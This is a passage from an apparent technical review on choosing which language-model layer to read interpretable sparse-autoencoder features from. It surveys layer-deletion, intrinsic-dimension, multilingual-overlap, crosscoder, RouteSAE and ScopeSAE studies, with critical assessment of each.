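Individual sentences did not always follow the average order. In a sentence about someone who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first classified Toronto as a city, then reclassified it as an organisation (a sports team) after identifying it as the thing being smoked. BERT attends to words on both sides, so it could use "in the playoffs" to interpret "toronto". A left-to-right model could do that only at a later token. BERT was also trained to fill in missing words rather than to continue a text, so its last layers are a poor guide to those of current language models.

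### Deleting and swapping layers

To look for stages, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed one layer at a time, or swapped two neighbouring layers, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They then compared the predictions with the originals on a million tokens of text. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, and models with more layers lost less. Removing or moving the first layer severely degraded the predictions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had similarly reported that deleting any single layer except the first barely affects the model's predictions.

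From these results and others, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

- **Detokenization.** The first layers join nearby tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers goes disproportionately to the previous five tokens.
- **Feature engineering.** Through the rest of the first half, the model builds features that depend on context. Applying the logit lens here shows little progress towards the final prediction.
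- **Prediction ensembling.** From about the midpoint, neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become more common. Their number peaks at about 85% depth.
- **Residual sharpening.** In the last few layers, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber them, and the model settles on its final probabilities.

The first stage and the last two have the most direct support. Deleting a layer shows how much the model depends on it, but not what it represents, so the claim that features grow more abstract in the second stage rests mainly on earlier studies that Lad and colleagues cite. The logit lens can also fail on vectors that are not yet in the form required for output, so little progress on that measure in the first half of the model does not prove that those layers contribute nothing to the prediction.

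Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that several stages can overlap. Their figures average over many tokens, so a particular kind of token may not follow the same pattern. The stages can still help narrow the range of layers to try when choosing an SAE. Removing one middle layer has little effect, which suggests that neighbouring layers often perform similar computations.

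### Intrinsic dimension

A vector in a 7-billion-parameter model may have 4,096 entries, but these entries do not vary independently. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe how the vectors vary. For example, each point on a curved wire has three coordinates, but the wire has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because one number gives the position along it.

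One can estimate it from distances between neighbouring points. In $d$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^d$. If $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, then

$$\frac{2k}{k} \approx \left(\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k}\right)^d, \qquad d \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(r_{2k}/r_k)}$$

The dimension is about 1 if the 20th neighbour is twice as far away as the 10th, and about 20 if it is 3.5% further away.

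*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) used a more careful version of this estimate on five models with 32 layers each. It took each layer's vectors at the last token of 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection. In four of the models, the peak in intrinsic dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly subsided by layer 20 (roughly 20% to 60% depth). In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, the peak lasted from layer 17 to layer 23. The peak disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words, so it seems to depend on the model processing meaningful text.

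A high dimension does not by itself show that a layer's representations are abstract, so Cheng and colleagues also trained probes at every layer. Probes for the words in a sentence lost accuracy in the early layers, particularly as the dimension rose, and regained some of it after the peak. Probes for whether a sentence was grammatical or made sense reached their best accuracy, or close to it, during the peak and stayed near that level in most later layers.

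Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found a related pattern in brain scans of people taking in language. How well a layer predicted the brain responses closely followed its intrinsic dimension, and intermediate layers predicted them better than output layers did. The model's first phase of processing took up fewer layers as training went on. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that models with an earlier peak tended to predict text better, though they compared only five models. A depth that works well in one model may therefore be too early or too late in another.

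### A dip in the middle

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe at each layer to recover the input token from its vector. They tested models from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, as well as models trained to produce text embeddings. The probe did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, then partly recovered before getting worse again near the end. This matches what Cheng and colleagues found with word probes.

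On tests of meaning, such as classifying texts and retrieving relevant ones, scores for the ordinary language models rose at first, fell at around 40% to 60% depth, and recovered near the top. The best scores usually came from the last few layers (though not always the very last) rather than from the layers where words were hardest to read.

Rizwan and colleagues also checked whether a sentence was closer to a paraphrase in different words than to a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. Models made errors on this test at every depth. Even the embedding models did poorly when the sentences differed only in an attribute, such as a colour, or in who did what to whom.

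These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that probes stay accurate from the intrinsic-dimension peak onwards. The studies used different models and tasks. Rizwan and colleagues also got their clearest dip by averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a text, whereas Cheng and colleagues used only the last token's vector. Neither study tested SAE features. But Neuronpedia's default layer for Gemma 3 4B, layer 17, falls inside the dip, so users of that model have good reason to test layer 22 as well.

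### Features shared between languages

Translations offer another test of abstraction, because a feature that fires on a paragraph in both English and Chinese is unlikely to depend on particular words. In March 2025 Anthropic ran paragraphs on many subjects through Claude 3.5 Haiku, along with French and Chinese translations. For each pair of languages and each layer, the researchers listed the features active anywhere in each version. With $A$ and $B$ for the two sets of features, they measured

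$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If 50 features are active in English, 60 in French and 30 in both, the overlap is 30/80, or 0.375. The researchers compared the overlap they measured with that between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared. The overlap was greater than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets.

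Similarly, when Claude was asked in English, French and Chinese for the opposite of "small", 20 of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the computation were active in all three languages. But the shared features for "large" often had stronger direct effects on the English word than on words in other languages.

One explanation might be that models mostly learn from English and translate everything into it. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models themselves, with between 20% and 90% English and the rest split evenly between German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They also trained a model on equal parts of those four languages and no English. They gave each feature a score based on the share $p_l$ of its active passages that came from language $l$:

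$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} p_l \ln p_l$$

A feature scores 1 if it is active equally often in all five languages, 0.43 if it is active equally often in two, and 0 if it is active in only one. The average score rose and then fell with depth in every 12-layer model. In the model without English, it peaked at layers 5 and 6, so the pattern does not require a dominant language. The pattern did not appear in a four-layer model, whose layers all had similar scores.

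Both studies found that the earliest layers were also language-specific, whereas the SAE catalogues had mainly shown that languages share fewer features in later layers. Part of the reason may be that early layers assemble words from tokens. Harrasse and colleagues' tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, and much of the processing up to layer 3 went into putting them back together. However, when words were whole tokens, the researchers sometimes found features as early as layer 0 that linked words with the same meaning across languages.

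### Early features that return near the output

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) compared layers by applying the SAE from one layer to the activations of all the others. They used Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, and trained SAEs on exam questions from 57 subjects. Features from layers 0 and 2 were very active in the early layers, mostly inactive in the middle layers, and partly active again in the last ones. Features from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly near their own layers, while those from layer 30 stayed active through the upper layers.

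This looks like the same rise and fall. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that early and late layers may both represent details of particular tokens, while the middle layers process something else. However, their SAEs make it hard to tell what faded. Each had only 512 features, a tenth as many as the activation vector has entries, and allowed exactly one feature to be active per question. If the middle layers' vectors all had a large component in common, the same feature could be the active one for almost every question, and the others would appear inactive even if the information they represent was still there.

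The researchers also used only the vector at the last token of each question and its answer options. In the first layers, that vector can contain little information beyond the last word or two. A feature labelled as physics that fires there is unlikely to be detecting a physics problem. It may respond to a number or a unit in the final answer option, and if it fires again near the output, the model could be about to produce a similar token. An SAE can also decompose vectors from another layer incorrectly, as the toy SAE did. Sawmya and colleagues describe their work as mainly descriptive and do not test these explanations.

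### Where this suggests looking for a concept

These studies suggest that abstraction tends to rise over the first part of a model and fall towards the end. It falls mostly because information about words returns, since information about meaning often remains readable. This supports starting near the middle for a concept, as the SAE catalogues also suggested. In Gemma 3 4B, someone looking for vegetation under any name, or for factories that the text calls plants, could try layers 9, 17 and 22. Someone who wants the model to write "plant" as its next word should include layer 29. These are predictions based on whole activations and a few kinds of feature, so the results of an example test or a steering test should take precedence.

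A probe can read a concept at a layer that does not use it, so evidence from probes is open to the same objection as an example test. Tenney and colleagues make this point about their own results. The objection matters a great deal to someone who wants to explain why the model gave a particular answer, but it hardly matters to someone who wants to flag texts about plants, because a feature that reliably detects the concept is useful whether or not the model relies on it.

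The usual way to test whether a model uses a feature is to remove the feature's contribution and see whether the output changes. A change shows that the model was using the feature, but the absence of one is ambiguous, because models can lose a whole middle layer and still make mostly the same predictions. Lad and colleagues suspect that models contain parallel paths that make up for the loss, and near-copies of a feature in neighbouring layers could do the same for a single concept. Removing all the copies at once would be a stronger test, but it would first require working out which features in different layers are copies.

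## Features and autoencoders that span several layers

Knowing which features in different layers are near-copies would also help users choose a layer. If the best feature for a concept at layer 10 has near-copies at layers 9 and 11, it hardly matters which of the three layers a user picks. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) looked for such copies throughout GPT-2 Small. Other researchers have trained one autoencoder on many layers, so that a user can find a feature first and then determine its layer.

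### Matching features between neighbouring layers

Balcells and colleagues used SAEs with 24,576 features for each of the model's 12 layers. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and compared every feature with every feature in the next layer, which makes over six billion pairs. Their main measure was the Pearson correlation between the two features' strengths, $a_t$ and $b_t$, on each token $t$:

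$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(b_t - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \sum_t (b_t - \bar{b})^2}}$$

A feature counted as passed through if some feature in the next layer had a correlation of at least 0.95 with it. An experimenter chose this threshold by reading the labels of feature pairs with various correlations and judging whether the two features meant the same thing. Features in pairs below the threshold were often related but different. For example, a feature for places in British Columbia had a correlation of 0.83 with one for places followed by an abbreviated state name.

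Balcells and colleagues report that, by this standard, more than half of the features appear and disappear at each layer, and that this share rises to 80% in the later layers.

Some features last much longer. This chain covers the first six layers:

| Layer | Neuronpedia's label | Correlation with the next layer's feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Terms related to panic and anxiety | 0.97 |
| 1 | Phrases related to feelings of intense fear or alarm | 0.99 |
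| 2 | Instances of the word "panic" | 0.99 |
| 3 | Words related to feelings of fear or distress | 0.99 |
| 4 | Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis | 0.98 |
| 5 | Words related to the concept of panic | 0.96 |

These SAEs read the residual stream just before each layer, so the feature at layer 0 can depend only on the token and its position. It must be responding to the word "panic" or something very close to it, and the high correlations mean the later features mostly do too. The drift from a word towards an emotion is therefore probably only in the labels. Only three of the six labels contain "panic", so a search for that exact word would miss half of the chain.

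When two highly correlated features have unrelated labels, at least one label is probably wrong. Balcells and colleagues found several errors this way. For example, a feature at layer 0 had a label about padding and cushioning, but it fires on the words "pad" and "pads".

Features without a close match in the previous layer sometimes combine several earlier ones. A layer 2 feature for Estonia almost never fired unless two layer 1 features had also fired, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Other features become more specialised. One layer 2 feature responds to the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related layer 4 feature responds mainly to evidence in court, so layer 4 is the better choice for someone interested in legal evidence.

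A feature could also seem to disappear because the next layer's SAE failed to learn it. To check, the researchers looked for the missing features' directions in the part of the next layer's activations that its SAE could not reconstruct. They found no sign of those directions and suggest that the features may have split or merged. But two SAEs can also divide up the same activations differently. Training two SAEs on a single layer and counting the features that don't match would show how much of the turnover comes from the SAEs rather than the model.

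Later work describes more continuity. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research for the claim that most features in the residual stream stay relatively unchanged across layers. It describes matching two layers with a permutation, which gives every feature exactly one partner, however poor the match. A threshold of 0.95 rejects many decent matches, so the two approaches can easily give different impressions of the same model.

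One can also match features using the SAEs' weights, without running any text. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) does this and finds that matching works best at a particular level of sparsity. In Llama 3.1 8B, matching became harder when more than 100 features were active at once. Balcells and colleagues briefly tried comparing feature directions in GPT-2 Small and found it less useful than comparing activations.

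### Why neighbouring layers often tie

The correlation between two features limits how differently they can score on an example test. The Matthews correlation from the section on example tests is a Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no variables, so the same mathematics applies. Suppose feature A has a correlation of $r_A$ with the concept and a correlation of $r_{AB}$ with feature B in the next layer. Feature B's correlation with the concept must then lie in this range:

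$$r_A r_{AB} \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_A^2)(1 - r_{AB}^2)}$$

If $r_A$ is 0.80 and $r_{AB}$ is 0.99, B's score is between 0.71 and 0.88. If the difference between A and B has nothing to do with the concept, B's score is 0.79, and 100 texts would be too few to distinguish the two layers. With an $r_{AB}$ of 0.95, the range widens to between 0.57 and 0.95. Two features that match at the threshold may therefore still differ in how well they capture the concept, so both are worth testing.

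Neighbouring layers should tie most often when a user is looking for a particular word. Cho and colleagues compared the labels of matched features at layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2 Small. The average label similarity was 0.68 for the pairs with the most similar directions and 0.16 for those with the least similar. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 0.61 and 0.32. Most of the very similar pairs in GPT-2 Small responded to a single name, such as "Cruz" or "Scott". Features that combine context seem to change more between layers, so a user looking for any mention of vegetation, whatever the wording, may find larger differences between neighbouring layers.

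In larger models, more layers may tie for best. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, found that neighbouring layers had more similar activation vectors in larger Pythia models. Each layer tends to change the residual stream less when a model has more layers. This suggests that the high turnover of features between layers in GPT-2 Small overstates how much the choice between layers 16 and 17 matters in Gemma 3 4B, though nobody seems to have repeated the count in Gemma.

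### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on residual stream vectors taken after every layer. Each layer's vector for a token is a separate training example, so a text of 1,000 tokens gives 12,000 examples in a 12-layer model. Each feature has the same direction at every layer, and one can see where it is active by running the SAE on the same text at each layer.

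An ordinary SAE is much less reliable away from its own layer. This table gives the fraction of variance that different SAEs for Pythia-70M left unexplained, where 0 is a perfect reconstruction:

| Training data | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 0 only | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Layer 2 only | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
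| Layer 4 only | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| All layers | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Applying the layer 2 SAE to an adjacent layer roughly quadruples its error. Pythia-70M has only six layers, so one step covers a sixth of the model, and the error would probably grow more slowly in a deeper model. The shared SAE does almost as well at each layer as the SAE trained for that layer. Training the shared SAE takes about as much compute as training a separate SAE for every layer on the same text. The results were worse for Gemma 2 2B, where replacing the activations with the reconstructions raised prediction loss by 1.48, compared with 0.35 for Llama 3.2 3B.

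The researchers expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream carries information forward. Instead, a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, but at different layers for different tokens. They measured this with the variance of the layer number $L$, weighting each layer by the feature's strength there. For feature $J$ and token $T$, they computed two ratios:

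$$R_{\text{feature}} = \frac{E[\text{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\text{Var}(L)}, \qquad R_{\text{token}} = \frac{E[\text{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{E[\text{Var}(L \mid J)]}$$

For example, a feature in a 12-layer model might be equally active at layers 3 and 4 on one token, and at layers 8 and 9 on another. The variance of its layers is 0.25 for each token alone and 6.5 over both tokens together, so $R_{\text{token}}$ is about 4%. If all the features together are spread evenly over the 12 layers, the total variance is 11.9, and $R_{\text{feature}}$ is about 55%.

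Across the models tested, $R_{\text{feature}}$ was between 54% and 88%, while $R_{\text{token}}$ was about 1% to 10%, so the invented feature is fairly typical. The best layer for a concept may therefore depend on the text. A model might represent a factory at an early layer when the text says "factory", but only at a later one when it has to infer that "plant" means a factory.

These results seem to conflict with the long chains that Balcells and colleagues found, in which features in neighbouring layers fire on almost the same tokens. One explanation is that the direction for a concept drifts from layer to layer. Separate SAEs can learn the new direction at each layer, but a shared SAE has to switch to a different feature. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for drift by translating each layer's activations towards the form they take at the last layer, but this did not clearly make features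 active at more layers. Another possible cause is that their SAE allows only 32 active features per token at each layer, so a feature can drop out when others become stronger, even if its information is still in the residual stream.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is an autoencoder that reads several layers at once and gives each feature one strength per token for all of them. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the idea in 2024. As *fmxcoders* (2026) describes the standard version, each layer has its own encoder and decoder, but the features are shared:

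$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma\left(\sum_l \mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}^{l}\mathbf{x}_l + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_l = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}^{l}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}^{l}$$

A crosscoder has a separate decoder for each layer, so a feature can have a different direction at each layer. If the direction for vegetation is (1, 0) at layer 5 and (0, 1) at layer 6, a crosscoder can represent both with a single feature, while a multi-layer SAE would need two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that crosscoders remove duplicate features and help show which features persist and which are modified by later layers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) distinguishes this design, which rebuilds the same layers it reads, from causal crosscoders, which predict later layers from earlier ones.

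A crosscoder adds up evidence from all layers to compute a feature's activation, so the activation does not directly show at which layer the feature is active on a particular token. Lawson and colleagues started with a similar design and gave it up partly for this reason. A user can instead compare the lengths of the feature's decoder vectors across layers. If they are long at layers 8 to 14 and close to zero elsewhere, the feature mainly helps to reconstruct the activations at those layers. Activation vectors usually get longer with depth, so the user has to normalise them first or late layers will look more important than they are.

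Lindsey and colleagues found features whose decoder vectors were long in most layers and gradually changed direction with depth. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), several layers may have formed such a feature together, or an early layer may have formed it and later layers amplified it. If later layers only amplified it, a user could reasonably take the feature from an early layer, but if several layers formed it together, no single layer would contain all of it.

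Crosscoders also take more memory, because one that covers nine layers has about nine times as many weights as an SAE of the same width. They can also be hard to train well. When Zeng and colleagues trained one on nine layers of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct as a comparison for ScopeSAE, only 8.8% of its features ever fired on the evaluation texts, compared with 97% for an ordinary SAE. This is one implementation by a group proposing a different method, so it may not be representative.

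### A router that picks a layer for each token

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, proposed RouteSAE, in which a small router picks a layer for each token and a shared SAE works on that layer's vector. They trained it on layers 3 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The router adds up the token's vectors from all nine layers, multiplies the sum by a learned matrix and turns the results into probabilities:

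$$\mathbf{p} = \text{softmax}\left(\mathbf{W}_{\text{router}} \sum_i \mathbf{x}_i\right), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i p_i$$

The SAE then reconstructs the vector from layer $i^*$, scaled by that layer's probability. The router adds only about 18,000 weights to an SAE with 67 million.

Shi and colleagues report that, with 64 features active per token, RouteSAE found 22.5% more interpretable features than an ordinary SAE at layer 11. They also report that the router's weights formed a U shape over the layers, with both early and late layers contributing.

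When Zeng and colleagues trained RouteSAE on the same model and range of layers, the router chose layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens. They also found slightly fewer interpretable features than in an ordinary SAE (2,784 against 2,916). They think the router tends to choose whichever layer is easiest to reconstruct because it is trained on reconstruction error. Shi and colleagues themselves note that reconstruction gets harder with depth.

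The two accounts may not contradict each other, because Shi and colleagues describe the router's weights, while Zeng and colleagues count its choices. If the router gave layer 3 a probability of 0.20 on every token, layer 11 a probability of 0.16 and the seven layers between them about 0.09 each, the weights would form a U, but the router would choose layer 3 every time. The training runs may also have produced different weights, since Shi and colleagues say that the weights depend on the SAE's width and sparsity. Counting the choices in Shi and colleagues' original model would settle the question.

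The paper's own control also raises doubts about the learned router. A version with random routing, which gave all layers equal weight, sometimes found more features than the learned router, though its count fell faster when more features could be active at once. The random-routing version's features also got higher interpretability scores than those of the ordinary SAE. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using several layers rather than from the learned router.

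### Picking the layer that matters for the next token

Zeng and colleagues designed ScopeSAE to pick the layer that matters most for predicting the next token. Let $\mathbf{h}_l$ be a token's vector at layer $l$, and $J$ the log-probability that the model gives to the next token. The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{h}_l} J$ shows how quickly $J$ changes when one changes each entry of the vector. ScopeSAE multiplies the gradient by the vector, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

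$$s_l = \nabla_{\mathbf{h}_l} J \cdot \mathbf{h}_l, \qquad l^* = \arg\max_l s_l$$

Suppose the vector is (3, 4) at layer 4, with a gradient of (0.1, −0.05), and (5, 1) at layer 9, with a gradient of (0.1, 0.2). The scores are 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so ScopeSAE uses layer 9 for this token. The full method also standardises each token's scores across the layers, supposedly to correct for differences in gradient size. This can't change which layer scores highest, because it subtracts the same number from every score and then divides by the same positive number.

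ScopeSAE chose vectors from all nine layers. It chose layer 11 most often, for 17.8% of tokens, followed by layer 3, for 15.4%. Zeng and colleagues then trained one SAE with 16,384 features on the chosen vectors. This SAE had 5,319 interpretable features, compared with 2,916 for the single-layer SAE at layer 11.

A feature counted as "interpretable" if it reached a strength of 15 in at least four contexts, so the count also depends on the scale of the activations. Nobody checked all 5,319 features for a clear meaning. GPT-4o rated 100 features from each SAE on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.44 for ScopeSAE and 4.15 for the single-layer SAE. ScopeSAE's advantage is much smaller in these ratings than in the counts. Some of its extra features may also be versions of the same feature at different layers. The average similarity between feature directions was low, but an average over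 millions of pairs can be low even when quite a few pairs are nearly identical.

Zeng and colleagues found similar numbers of features with single-layer SAEs at every layer where they trained them, from 2,675 at layer 15 to 3,135 at layer 6. The total number of features therefore helps little in choosing a layer. Two layers with about 3,000 features each can still differ a lot in how well they represent sarcasm.

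Most ScopeSAE features are specific to one layer. Of 100 sampled features, 87 had all their strongest activations in a single layer, and another eight had at least 80% of theirs in one. The layer at which a feature activated varied much more in the multi-layer SAE. Part of the reason may be that ScopeSAE encodes only one layer per token, and that this check covered only each feature's strongest activations. ScopeSAE seems to behave rather like several small single-layer SAEs combined in one dictionary.

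### Steering with ScopeSAE

To compare the methods for steering, Zeng and colleagues used a dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot responses. They picked features that were more active on one kind than the other, then amplified or suppressed them while the model answered new prompts. GPT-4o judged whether each new answer was better than the original. These are the percentages of comparisons that the steered answer won:

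| Change to the features | Expected result | Single-layer SAE | RouteSAE | ScopeSAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amplify helpful ones | Above 50 | 26.0 | 46.0 | 62.5 |
| Suppress helpful ones | Below 50 | 34.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 |
| Amplify harmful ones | Below 50 | 50.0 | 36.0 | 35.7 |
| Suppress harmful ones | Above 50 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 62.9 |

Only ScopeSAE moved the answers in the expected direction in all four cases, but the samples are small. The researchers describe 50 prompts for each feature and direction, although ScopeSAE's percentages fit totals of 40 and 70 comparisons better. With 40 comparisons, 62.5% has a standard error of nearly eight points, so that result alone could be chance, but the four results together are more convincing.

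The comparison could also favour one method because all of them used the same steering strength, 10. When Zeng and colleagues doubled the strength, ScopeSAE's success rate for amplifying helpful features fell from 62.5% to 17.5%, because the text often became incoherent. A strength of 10 may already have been too high for the single-layer SAE. A fairer test would tune the strength for each method. It would also include single-layer SAEs from several depths, since the one tested was at layer 11 of a 16-layer model.

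ScopeSAE also changes the model's predictions even without steering. Replacing the chosen vectors with their reconstructions lowered the average prediction loss by 0.20, whereas ordinary SAEs raise it. The loss fell by 0.44 on tokens the model had predicted correctly and rose by 0.14 on the others. The reconstructions therefore seem to make the model more confident in its predictions, whether they are right or wrong.

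### When the choice collapses onto one layer

A more obvious way to measure a layer's importance would be to set the token's whole vector at that layer to zero and see how much the prediction suffers. Zeng and colleagues tried this, and it chose layer 3, the earliest available, for every token. They also tried removing only what each layer had added to the stream:

| Rule for choosing the layer | Tokens from layer 3 | Tokens from layer 11 | Interpretable features |
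| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always layer 11 | 0% | 100% | 2,916 |
| RouteSAE's router | 99.4% | 0.01% | 2,784 |
| Zeroing the whole vector | 100% | 0% | 3,353 |
| Removing the layer's own addition | 17.5% | 15.8% | 5,040 |
| Gradient times activation (ScopeSAE) | 15.4% | 17.8% | 5,319 |

They attribute the collapse to zeroing the stream at layer 3, which ruins the input to every later layer, so the test measures that damage instead of what layer 3 contributes. This is plausible but perhaps incomplete, since zeroing the stream at layer 11 also erases everything that the earlier layers wrote. In any case, the test can't be used to choose a layer for a concept, because it gives the same result for every token.

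The result also weakens the theoretical case for ScopeSAE. Zeng and colleagues derive their score as an approximation of the effect of zeroing the vector. If it were a good approximation, it would also have chosen layer 3 every time. The approximation holds only for small changes, and zeroing a whole vector is a very large one. The score may still be useful, but the evidence for it has to come from the features it finds.

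The last two rules selected from across the layers and found over 5,000 features, while the rules that used only one layer found about 3,000. The comparison doesn't include a rule that picks layers at random, which would show how much the particular choices matter.

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains features at every layer instead of picking one. The features at each layer learn to predict those at the next, starting from the output and working backwards. This should favour features that matter for the output. Each layer still has its own features, so a user with a concept in mind would still have to compare layers.

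### From a feature to its layer

RouteSAE and ScopeSAE choose a layer for each token, and neither takes a concept as input. In "the oak lost its leaves", ScopeSAE is meant to choose the layer that matters most for predicting the word after "oak", and that prediction might depend more on grammar than on trees. Averaging its choices over many sentences about trees would show which layers matter most for processing those sentences, but much of that processing has nothing to do with trees.

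A user can still get a layer from these methods by finding the feature first:

1. Run texts with and without the concept through the shared autoencoder, and find the feature that best separates them. This is an ordinary example test with one dictionary to search, though the public collections of labels are of no help here.
2. Record which layers the feature comes from on new texts with the concept. With ScopeSAE, these are the chosen layers. With a multi-layer SAE, they are the layers where the feature is strongest, and with a crosscoder, those where its decoder vector is longest.
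3. In the ordinary SAEs for those layers, look for features that fire on the same tokens, and test them on held-out texts.

In a hypothetical example, a multi-layer SAE for a 26-layer model has a good vegetation feature. On new texts about vegetation, 70% of the feature's total activation is at layers 9 to 13, and the rest is spread thinly over the other layers. The user then needs to search only the five ordinary SAEs at those layers instead of all 26. If the activation were spread evenly over all the layers, the choice of layer would probably matter little for this feature.

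A layer found with ScopeSAE should be interpreted with more caution. One of its features responds to evaluative words such as "positive", "negative" and "adverse", and all 49 of its strongest activations came from layer 11, which suggests that such words affect the next token most at that depth. The model can recognise the word "positive" much earlier, so earlier layers are also worth testing for detecting evaluative language. Layer 11 is a more natural place to start for changing what the model writes.

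A shared autoencoder is often unavailable. Lawson and colleagues released theirs, but the one for Gemma 2 2B reconstructs the model's activations poorly, and Zeng and colleagues trained ScopeSAE only on Llama and Qwen models. The main ScopeSAE training run took about eight hours on one graphics processor, which is practical for a model with a billion parameters but less so for a large one.

Users of ordinary SAEs can get some of the same benefit by matching features across layers. After finding a good feature at layer 12, they can compute its correlation with every feature at layers 11 and 13 on the same texts, then continue in both directions until no close match remains. If the chain runs from layer 9 to layer 15, testing the features at layers 9, 12 and 15 should show whether the concept becomes clearer across those layers. The set of texts should include some without the concept and be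 large enough that a few shared activations can't produce a high correlation by chance.
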